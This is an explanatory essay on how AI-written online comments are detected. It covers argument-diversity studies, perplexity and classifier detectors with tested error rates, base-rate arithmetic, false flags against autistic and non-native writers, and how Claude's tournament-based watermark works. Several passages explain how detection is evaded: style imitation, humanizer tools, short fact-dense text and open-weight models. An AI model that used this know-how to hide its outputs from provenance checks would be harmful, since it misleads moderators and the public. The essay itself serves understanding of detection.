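Models differ from people in what they argue as well as how they write. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the main arguments in human essays were unique, compared with 3.4% of those in AI essays.

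An argument counted as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with any other in its group. A larger group offers more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew equally large samples of human and AI arguments. For a group of *N* arguments, one that matches *d* others has this probability of being unique in a sample of *m*:

C(*N* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*N* − 1, *m* − 1)

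Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose nine people write essays and two of them make the same argument. If one of those two essays is in a sample of five, the probability that the other is missing from the sample is 35/70, or 50%.

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated the same argument, that Americans should keep essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or cultural differences in what counts as clean.

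This large contrast would be less useful in a comment thread than the two percentages suggest. The newspaper had invited its writers to contribute to a debate, and editors presumably don't invite five people to make the same point. Ordinary commenters repeat one another much more. The researchers also used one representative argument for each AI model, which hides some of the variation between a model's answers. Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%.

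Even where the models' arguments do resemble one another, readers can see this only by comparing several texts. A single comment contains one main argument, and 77% of the models' arguments substantially overlapped with something a human had written in the same debate. A moderator who saw 30 new accounts make the same case against rent caps in different words would have reason to investigate, but the accounts might belong to one person using a chatbot or to 30 landlords who had read the same newsletter.

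*How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025) reports a similar contrast between single comments and large collections. The researchers had GPT-4 imitate Reddit users discussing the 2016 US election, and could hardly tell its comments from real ones in random samples. But when software represented each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, the real and artificial comments formed clearly separated groups.

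### What the sample comment gives away

The comment on rent caps begins "You are wrong", without any of the politeness typical of an uninstructed model. It doesn't hedge or use any of the well-known AI words, and "I managed 60 flats" sounds personal. A reader relying on the cues that most people use would conclude that a human wrote it.

A little evidence does suggest that a model wrote the text. The grammar is perfect, there are no contractions, and three of the five sentences supply evidence in much the same flat tone. A model would also be likely to choose the main argument, that rent caps reduce building and maintenance. But this is a standard argument among human opponents of rent caps too, and a property manager who writes carefully could have produced all of these features.

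A reader's overall impression adds very little. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a thread are AI-written, and that a reader is as good at spotting them as the people who debated GPT-4. The reader would call 75% of the AI comments AI, along with 48% of the human ones. The probability that a comment the reader suspects really is AI would then be

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.48) ≈ 15%

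The reader's suspicion has raised the probability that the argument is machine-written from 10% to 15%, so about six out of seven accusations would be false. Suspicion from a reader as good as the five frequent AI users would raise it to about 76%, but those five had whole articles to read.

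## Tests of software that detects AI-written text

Software can score every comment on a busy site, which five practised readers can't do. The best commercial detectors now make very few mistakes on passages of several hundred words, as long as the AI-written ones came from a simple request. They miss more AI-written text when the model imitates a particular author, and short texts give them much less evidence. Some don't accept texts as short as the sample comment.

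### How a detector reaches its verdict

One common method measures how predictable each word is. The software feeds the text to a language model and notes the probability that the model gives to each word, given the words before it. It then combines these probabilities into a single number, the text's *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−[ln P(word 1) + ln P(word 2) + … + ln P(word *n*)] / *n*)

In an invented example, if a model gives the four words in "Building permits fell 31%" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 7. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely words. Language models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much predictability varies within a text, on the theory that models write more uniformly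 than people.

Human writing can be predictable too. Pangram, which sells a rival kind of detector, points out that perplexity detectors tend to label the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. That text appears thousands of times in language models' training data, so the models can easily predict every word in it.

Statistics make a comment look less predictable, and therefore more human, whoever wrote it, because exact figures are hard to predict. After "permits fell", for example, any exact percentage has a low probability. Some freely available detectors partly correct for this. Binoculars divides a text's average unpredictability by the level expected from a second model's predictions at the same positions, while Fast-DetectGPT subtracts an expected value instead.

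Pangram's own detector is a *classifier*, a neural network that learned from labelled examples. For every human text in its training collection, the company had a model write another of the same length, tone and topic, so the network can't rely on topic and has to find differences in style. The human texts date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were widespread. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, is also a trained classifier. Nobody can trace how such a network arrived at a result, and The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called the system a black box. A moderator who removed a comment because of a high score couldn't tell its writer which words had caused the score.

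Neither method checks whether a claim is true. If permits really fell 31% and the writer put 13%, a model would probably give both figures about the same low probability, so the perplexity would hardly change. A classifier learns from labels that record who wrote each text, not whether it is accurate. If anything, a perplexity detector might be slightly more likely to flag well-known true facts, because models can predict them more easily.

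### Passages of 500 words

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai that were available in June 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all written before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author, one from a prompt of a few words and one in imitation of the author's style, for a total of 297 AI passages of each kind.

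| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plainly prompted AI missed | Imitations missed | Imitations missed, blogs | Imitations missed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 6% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 29% |

All three detectors had almost no trouble with plainly prompted text. They did much worse on imitations, although they work in different ways, and Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing. Epoch AI did not test other forms of evasion, such as manual editing and paraphrasing tools.

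The test doesn't show why scientific writing was the hardest. The conventions of scientific writing may leave an author less room for a personal style, which would make human and machine versions more alike. A comment on rent caps is closer to a blog post in tone, but it cites figures and studies, as a scientific article does. It is unclear whether the table's results for blog posts or for scientific writing better indicate how well detectors would work on such a comment.

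Pangram and GPTZero did not flag any human-written text as AI in this test. All 19 false positives came from Originality.ai, 16 of them on fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, which included Reddit posts. Desai and colleagues report that a newer version, Pangram 4.1, flagged none of their human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones.

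Zero mistakes in a test doesn't mean a rate of zero, though. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of human passages, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 495 of them without an error:

(1 − 0.006)^495 ≈ 0.05

Epoch AI's result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6% if the passages are independent. But they came in groups of five by the same author, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger. On a site with a million human comments a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 false alarms a month.

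The error rates also depend on which verdicts count as a detection. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return the verdict "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI treated this as a miss. Counting it as a detection would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. But it can also produce more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but counting "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Counting "mixed" verdicts also raised Pangram's rate a lot.

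### Under 50 words

The most useful figures on short text come from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). The two economists took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four models write matching ones. About 160 of the human passages, and a similar number from each model, were under 50 words, which the researchers call "stubs".

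Pooling their published rates by the approximate number of passages gives these results:

| Detector and length | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, all lengths | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram, under 50 words | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| GPTZero, all lengths | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero, under 50 words | 2.4% | 9.5% |

Both detectors were clearly less accurate on stubs, but Pangram did surprisingly well. Jabarian and Imas compared only these two commercial tools on stubs because Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short, although Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, reports that all three lost accuracy at this length. The researchers also tested RoBERTa, an old open detector trained on text from GPT-2, which wrongly flagged 29% to 49% of the human-written stubs as AI-generated.

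Detectors would probably do worse in a real comment thread, because the researchers chose the threshold for each genre that worked best on the texts they were testing. For Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, Pangram's best threshold was 0.0077 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a review could count as machine-written with a score below 1%. With a more ordinary threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages of all lengths, depending on the model. Many of these misses were probably short reviews, since the average scores of human and AI reviews were closer together than those of human and AI novels.

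The stubs weren't much like political comments either. Each model seems to have produced only nine news stubs, so Pangram's 22% miss rate on Claude Opus 4's news stubs probably means it missed two. One of the short AI texts that the researchers print as an example is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism. Recognising a text like that counts as a correct detection, but nobody would post it in an argument.

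Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI texts through commercial software meant to make them look human. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram never missed more than 5%. These results are from 2025, and both the detectors and the rewriting tools have changed since.

Short text is harder to classify because a perplexity detector averages a score over all the words, and an average of fewer words varies more by chance. If the word scores were independent, the spread of the average would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of words. If a developer used long texts to set a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed, it would be 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. For texts a quarter as long, the spread would be twice as large, so the same threshold would be only 1.16 standard deviations above the average,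 and about 12% of human texts would exceed it.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) works through this calculation and then shows that real detectors depart from it. The researchers used texts of 200 tokens to set a threshold that should have wrongly flagged 5% of human writing. On texts of 10 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29%. A simpler detector that used only the average log-probability of the words flagged 1%, because its average score for human writing also changed with length, in the opposite direction. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to 5%. This protects human writers but doesn't add the evidence that short texts lack, and the researchers recommend that a detector return no verdict when a text is too short.

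Some companies that offer AI detectors already set a minimum text length. Masrour (2025) explains in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* that Pangram requires at least 50 words. In the company's data, "delve" was nearly 15 times as common in AI texts as in human ones, but people also use the word, so the detector needs the surrounding sentences to judge which source is more likely. Originality.ai requires 100 words on its website. Its API has no minimum, but results are less accurate below 100 words, according to *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*.

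The sample comment falls short of both minimums, so a moderator who pasted it into either website should get no verdict. A programmer could probably still get a score from some detectors, as Jabarian and Imas did for their stubs, but scores are least informative for text this short. Adding sentences from elsewhere in the thread would meet the minimum but mix in other people's writing. Several comments from the same account would be better evidence, provided the same person or model wrote all of them.

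### Short posts full of facts

None of these tests used short, fact-dense political comments. Researchers who study politics often exclude short texts. For example, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) excluded campaign texts under 70 tokens.

Zhou and Zhan's *CrisisFake* (2026) came closest, with a test on social media posts about disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. They reduced each of 3,000 real posts to a card of facts. One card listed an earthquake in the Philippines, its magnitude of 7.2 and 82 reported deaths. They trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model to write such posts, and it wrote a new one from each card without seeing the original. They also made an emotional version of each AI post and a lightly proofread version of each human one, for 12,000 texts in all.

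The tests covered 14 combinations of detection method and language model, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen AI post scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, and most of the detectors rated the human posts as slightly more machine-like than the AI ones. With thresholds meant to limit false positives to 5%, the best combination caught 3.6% of the AI posts and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the human ones. OSM-Det, a separate detector made for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones at its normal setting.

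Retraining the last stage of OSM-Det on disaster posts raised its score to 0.82, but the detector apparently learned more about how the researchers had put their collection together than about how machines write. Zhou and Zhan found that a simple program using only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, scored 0.78 at separating the original human posts from the factual AI ones. When they removed most of these features, the score of a version of the retrained detector built for the same comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Similar shortcuts could inflate the results of other detectors trained and tested on one kind of post.

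In 7% of the sets, the AI post was identical to the proofread human post, so no software could tell them apart by their text. This may be a general problem with short factual writing, since there are few ways to report that an earthquake killed 82 people or that building permits fell 31% in the two years after the 2019 cap.

Still, these results are probably too pessimistic for the sample comment. Zhou and Zhan didn't test any commercial detectors, and their AI posts came from a model specially trained to write in that format. A typical chatbot's reply would probably be easier to recognise. At about 250 characters, the comment is also longer than many disaster posts, and it includes a verdict and a personal story as well as figures. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best detector's score on the same kind of measure improved by about 7.5%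 as post length increased from 50 characters to more than 150.

It is therefore uncertain how accurately detectors would classify a fact-dense comment of this length. Pangram made few errors on reviews and blogs, but detection was near chance on disaster posts. A direct test would need political rebuttals of 30 to 60 words written before ChatGPT's release, AI replies to the same posts, and versions of both with more and fewer figures.

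### What a flag means when few comments are AI-written

Suppose a site checks 10,000 comments with a detector that has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20%. The false positive rate is close to Pangram's on stubs. The false negative rate is much higher than Pangram's on stubs but about the same as Originality.ai's on imitations, and it seems a reasonable guess for short comments by people who don't want to be caught.

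If 5% of the comments are AI-written, there are 500 of them, and the detector catches 400. It also flags 1% of the 9,500 human comments, which is 95. So 400 of the 495 flags are right, or 81%. If only 1% are AI-written, the detector catches 80 of 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. Now just 80 of the 179 flags are right, or 45%, although the software is exactly the same. In general, for a base rate *b*,

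share of flags that are right = *b*(1 − FNR) / [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR]

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

| AI-written comments | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are right | Share of all comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 80 | 95% | 16.8% |

With these error rates, half of the flags are wrong when about 1.2% of the comments are AI-written. The false positive rate matters far more than the false negative rate. If 1% of the comments are AI-written, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would make 89% of the flags right. If the detector caught every AI comment but still wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones, only about half of the flags would be right.

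People who post often are more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If each comment carried an independent 1% risk of a false flag, someone who writes 100 comments a year would have a 63% chance of at least one. In practice, the risk is probably uneven, with most writers almost never falsely flagged and a few flagged repeatedly because of how they write. A second or third flag on the same account is therefore weaker evidence of machine writing than it would be if the risks were independent.

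### Whose writing the software wrongly flags

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested autistic writers' complaint that detectors often mistake their work for AI text. They compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and similar general forums. The detector they used flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After they adjusted for length and several features of style, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. In a second test, with every post cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher.

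The study used OpenAI's 2019 detector, which was built to recognise GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current commercial tools. The researchers also couldn't confirm which posters were autistic, and some posts were recent enough to include AI-written text. The gap is small, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Its cause is unclear, but perplexity doesn't explain it, because posts from the autism forums were on average no more predictable than the others.

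The other main concern is that detectors are more likely to flag text by non-native speakers of English. Chambers and Kelley summarise earlier work by Liang and colleagues, who found this bias in several popular detectors, including the same one from OpenAI. One explanation is that people writing in a second language use more predictable words and less varied sentences. Turnitin, which sells detection software, replied that its tool showed a significant difference only for texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words. This may reassure universities that check essays, but almost every comment in a political thread is under 300 words.

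Newer detectors may wrongly flag non-native English writers less often. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) notes that Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, has a lower false positive rate on non-native English than before, but gives no figure. None of the tests of current commercial detectors described here compared native and non-native writers of short comments.

What counts as a false flag also isn't always clear. Suppose a detector flagged the retired property manager's comment after a model had translated it from Polish. The flag would be correct if the site bans all AI-written text, but false if the ban covers only invented experience, because she really did manage 60 flats.

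In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers were twice as likely to say this as white and Latino teenagers. These are the teenagers' own reports, and they don't show how many of the accusations came from software.

### How much AI text there is on Reddit

Detectors are better suited to estimating how common AI text is than to judging individual comments, because researchers can correct a total for known error rates. Without a correction, the total can be badly off. In the example above, the software flagged 1.8% of comments when the true share was 1%, and 16.8% when it was 20%. False alarms inflate the estimate when AI text is rare, while misses lower it when AI text is common. The correction is

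true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

If 1.79% of texts are flagged, this gives the correct share of AI text, 1%. If the researchers assumed a false positive rate of 0.5% instead of the true 1%, their estimate would be 1.6%. When AI text is rare, a small error in the assumed false positive rate can affect the estimate more than a real change in how people write.

This is a reason for caution about the Reddit figures from La Cava and colleagues, such as the peak of 1.28% in r/politics. They excluded short comments, which left only 9.0 million of 38.1 million. They used Fast-DetectGPT, one of the methods that did no better than chance on disaster posts, although the comments they tested were much longer than those posts. Their strict threshold should have prevented most false alarms, but it probably also missed a lot of AI text. Of the five types of community they studied, discussion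 communities, including r/politics and r/changemyview, consistently had the lowest rates. La Cava and colleagues suggest that this is because people go there to express their own views. Peaks were higher in r/askscience (6.33%) and r/malefashionadvice (7.69%), both in July 2023. The data end in 2024, so current rates could be quite different.

A good way to measure false positives is to run the detector on text from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* did this with webpages from as early as 2019, when almost none could have been AI-written. For those years, the uncorrected detector gave a substantially higher share of AI-written pages than the corrected estimate. Error rates also varied with the type of site and the language. In a multilingual test, Binoculars caught only 15% of the non-English AI text, so a researcher who used it on a Polish forum might wrongly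 conclude that few people there used AI.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, set aside British and Swedish texts from before ChatGPT for the same purpose. They found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022. This shows that AI is used in political writing, but not how common it is in online arguments, because parliamentary statements and motions are much longer and more formal than comments.

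Two detectors can also give similar totals while disagreeing about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI. At these rates, if Pangram labelled 100 of 1,000 articles AI, GPTZero would label about 96 AI, but about 18 of those would be articles that Pangram had labelled human.

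In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) tracked signs that tend to accompany AI help, such as greater length and more predictable wording, across millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum. They did not classify individual comments, and they acknowledge that they can't tell for certain whether AI helped with any particular one. The signs became stronger after the release of ChatGPT, especially among people who seldom commented. Comments with strong signs of AI help were also more likely than others to echo the political position of the post they answered. If the signs are reliable, AI help in that forum more often produced agreement than a rebuttal like the one about rent caps.

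## The text watermark in Claude and what it shows about factual comments

Detectors such as Pangram have to infer a text's origin from its style. A company that runs a language model can instead hide a pattern in the model's word choices and test for it later. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its Claude models would start doing this to comply with a new European transparency rule. The method works well on long passages of ordinary prose, but a short comment full of figures is close to the worst case for it.

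### How a key settles the choice of word

A language model picks each word partly by chance, choosing more likely words more often. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the software instead computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. A reader can't see any difference, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words fit them better than chance would explain.

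Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the game from a record of the moves.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it holds a small tournament for each new word:

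1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a random-looking number, the seed.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss decides ties.
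5. The winner of the final round becomes the next word.

Suppose a model writing the sample comment has reached "found that repairs had". It draws "fallen" four times, "dropped" twice and "declined" twice, and the seed gives these scores:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fallen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| declined | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, one "fallen" meets another and advances, while the other two "fallen" entries lose to "dropped" and "declined". The remaining "dropped" and "declined" tie, and "dropped" wins the toss. In the second round, "fallen" beats one "dropped" on another toss, and the other "dropped" beats "declined". "Dropped" then wins the final, so the comment says that repairs had dropped by a fifth. A different key might have produced "fallen". Each word wins exactly as often as the model would normally have chosen it, averaged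 over all possible seeds.

To check a text, the key holder looks up the scores of its words and averages them over all rounds. Text written without the key averages about 0.5. Marked text averages more, because high-scoring words win more matches. The check requires only the text and the key, not the language model.

The real system works the same way but uses more rounds (30 in most of the paper's experiments). Google also tested whether users noticed any loss of quality by comparing ratings of about 20 million Gemini chatbot responses, some with the mark and some without. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by no more than 0.02%, which could easily be chance, so a marked argument should be about as persuasive as an unmarked one.

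### How much text a checker needs

The tournament can leave evidence only where the candidates differ. If all eight are "2023", then "2023" wins whatever its scores are.

The effect of this is easier to calculate for a simpler scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. In his scheme, the key and the preceding words give each possible next word a random-looking number *u* between 0 and 1. The software picks the word with the highest value of *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the word's probability. The key holder later recomputes *u* for each word in the text and gives the word a score:

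score = −ln(1 − *u*)

In unmarked text, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the score averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, the words tend to have a high *u*, and the average rises to 1 + *d*, where *d* depends on how much choice the model had. If only one word fits, the software picks it whatever its *u*, and the average stays at 1. If two words are equally likely, the software picks the one with the higher *u*, and the average is 1.5.

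Over *n* words, the mark adds about *d* × *n* to the total score, while the chance variation in that total grows only with the square root of *n*. The strength of the signal, in standard deviations, is therefore about

*d* × *n* / √*n* = *d*√*n*

*TextSeal* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, scales SynthID-Text's score by the square root of the text's length in the same way.

If a model has two equally good options for three words in every five and no choice for the others, *d* is 0.3. If it has two equally good options for only one word in five, *d* is 0.1. These values are illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't published the settings it uses for Claude. The last column of the table shows roughly how many marked texts a checker would catch with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones.

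| Length | *d* | Average signal (standard deviations) | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0.3 | 4.2 | 95% |
| 200 words | 0.1 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 43 words | 0.3 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 43 words | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4% |

A mark a third as strong needs nine times as much text to give the same signal, so at *d* = 0.1 a checker would need 1,800 words to reach 4.2 standard deviations.

Claude's real detector may do somewhat better than this. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than a scheme of Aaronson's type, especially when the model had few likely next words. But they point out that larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer likely next words, which leaves less room for any watermark.

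### The mark in a comment about rent caps

Factual passages generally carry less of the watermark because names, dates and figures leave little choice of word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice for the watermark to influence.

In the sample comment, a model that already had the facts could have written "mistaken" instead of "wrong", "dropped" instead of "fell", "showed" instead of "found", "conceded" instead of "admitted" and "ran" instead of "managed". There are perhaps three more places like these. Grammar or the facts largely determine the rest, including 31%, 2019, 4,100 and March 2023. If eight of the 43 words were free choices between two equally good options, *d* would be about 0.09, which is closest to the last row of the table. A checker would miss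 about 24 out of 25 such comments.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) uses a similar illustration, a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could be swapped for others. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in an unmarked version. If each word has an even chance of matching, an unmarked paragraph would still match seven or more times in 3.5% of cases, or about 350 false matches on a site with 10,000 human comments of this kind.

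Invented figures may be an exception. A model copying the fall in permits from an official page has only one number to write, but a model without that figure spreads its probability over many values, and the key then helps determine which one appears. In Aaronson's scheme, if 20 percentages were equally likely, the score for that word would average 3.6 instead of 1. A comment with several fabricated details could therefore carry a stronger mark than an accurate one. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a measured result, and the effect may be small in practice because later training tends to make a model's choices less varied. A high score also wouldn't show that a comment is false, since a free choice of adjectives raises the score in the same way.

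A checker could get more evidence by combining comments from one account. At *d* = 0.1, about 42 comments of this length would together give a signal of 4.2 standard deviations if Claude wrote all of them. Someone who posts one such comment a day would reach that number in six weeks. The signal would be much weaker for someone who uses Claude only occasionally.

European rules allow for this weakness. According to *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, the code of practice behind the marking exempts texts under 200 tokens. The sample comment is far shorter.

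### What a hit or a miss means

A hit means that Claude probably handled the text, not that it came up with the argument or wrote the first draft. If the retired property manager wrote her comment in Polish and had Claude translate it, the model would choose every English word, so the translation would carry the mark just as a generated comment would. If she wrote in English and asked Claude only to correct her grammar, only the corrected words could carry the mark, and there would probably be too few of them to detect it. A person can also trigger a hit by quoting someone else's Claude-written text.

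The mark doesn't show whether a claim is true either. Marked text can contain a correct permit figure or a fabricated one, and the property manager's count of 60 flats is no less accurate if Claude translated the sentence containing it. The mark also doesn't identify the user. Anthropic states that nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a conversation, so it can't show that one campaigner runs 30 accounts.

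The watermark has a clear advantage over detectors that judge style. Unmarked text matches the key only by chance, so people who write plain or predictable prose should be no more likely than others to be falsely flagged. This matters for autistic writers and people writing in a second language, whom some detectors have flagged more often. Dathathri and colleagues report that the method also works about equally well in different languages.

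How often false hits occur depends on the threshold, and neither of Anthropic's explanations gives an error rate or a minimum length. The figures for a short factual comment (4% of marked comments caught, 1% of others wrongly flagged) show what a result might be worth. Suppose that Claude wrote 10% of the comments in a thread. The probability that it wrote a flagged comment would be

(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 31%

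For a comment that wasn't flagged, the probability would be 9.7%, almost the same as before the check. A stricter threshold would make flags more reliable but rarer.

In longer texts, failing to find the watermark is stronger evidence that Claude didn't write the text, but still weak evidence that no AI did. Another company's model may have written it, which Anthropic's key can't detect. Claude may have written it before Anthropic added the watermark to that version of the model, or someone may have edited it heavily afterwards. A detector can also return no verdict when the evidence is weak, as Dathathri and colleagues suggest, and that would be the most honest result for most comments under 50 words.

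### Who can run the check

As of early December 2026, ordinary readers can't test a comment for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses can also check their own Claude output. Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations don't include volunteer moderators of forums like r/changemyview, but it plans to widen access. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI labs tightly control their detectors and keys.

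Anthropic lists 19 models that now mark text, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, although six of the older ones may not do so reliably in every configuration. The marking applies worldwide, including when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though Opus 3 appears to be an exception on those platforms.

Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Coverage was incomplete at first, and *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of the mark in text from Gemini 1.5 Flash accessed through the API. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash has it and that Google offers a public detector. But Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

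OpenAI was behind on text watermarking when Anthropic made its announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* describes OpenAI's watermarking in August as focused on images and audio, and Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to add text marking after the deadline. Because each company has its own key, and possibly its own method, a fact-checker would have to check a suspicious comment separately for every provider.

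Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a larger gap. The watermark is part of the software that picks each word, and people who run a model on their own computer control that software. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a watermark on these models is difficult. In the 77,000-person experiment, Hackenburg's team made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to post persuasive comments without a watermark doesn't need Claude.

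### Who bears the cost of a mark

Mike Masnick's main objection to the watermark, in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), is that if people with something to hide can use an unmarked model, it will disproportionately catch people who weren't hiding anything. Masnick uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he argues that a watermark reduces every kind of use to the question "did this use AI at all". He expects the many people who are hostile to any use of AI to use the detector to accuse others. In a later Techdirt article, he says such a crude label would affect legitimate users, including non-native English speakers and some disabled people.

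Some customers had the same worry. Slashdot quotes Richard Echols, an AI consultant who cancelled his subscription partly because the mark could appear on documents he had written himself and only edited with Claude. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that European law exempts text that a model only proofread, but Claude's watermark doesn't. Techdirt concedes that separating such text from the rest would be difficult and that lightly edited text is less likely to show the mark.

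Mowshowitz replies that more information is generally good and that people will soon get used to the watermark. He expects very few errors, far fewer than people make when they guess whether a text is AI-written. Worried writers could check their own work first, or ask Claude to point out mistakes and correct them by hand, which leaves no watermark.

The low error rate doesn't resolve Masnick's objection. In the case he describes, the detector correctly finds that Claude processed the text, but the accuser misinterprets what that means. Most people also can't check their own work yet. The advice about corrections is sound for someone who writes in English, but the property manager who needs a translation can't follow it.

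Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, gives a better reply in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). She argues that what other people infer from a mark is a problem of social norms and not Anthropic's fault, since the company has been open about what the mark means. She adds that marks would lose most of their usefulness if the law allowed them only on entirely AI-generated text. She also worries that automated moderation could come to treat a mark, or its absence, as a sign that a post is deceptive or untrue. Citing a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, she writes that no major platform had yet started filtering posts by watermark.

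For comments as short as the one on rent caps, Masnick's fear is probably premature, because the mark is usually too weak to support an accusation and few people can check for it. The risk is greater for someone who has Claude translate a post of several hundred words, because the mark would be easy to detect and the detector would give the same result if Claude had made up the whole post.

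## Automated fact-checking and AI-written Community Notes on X

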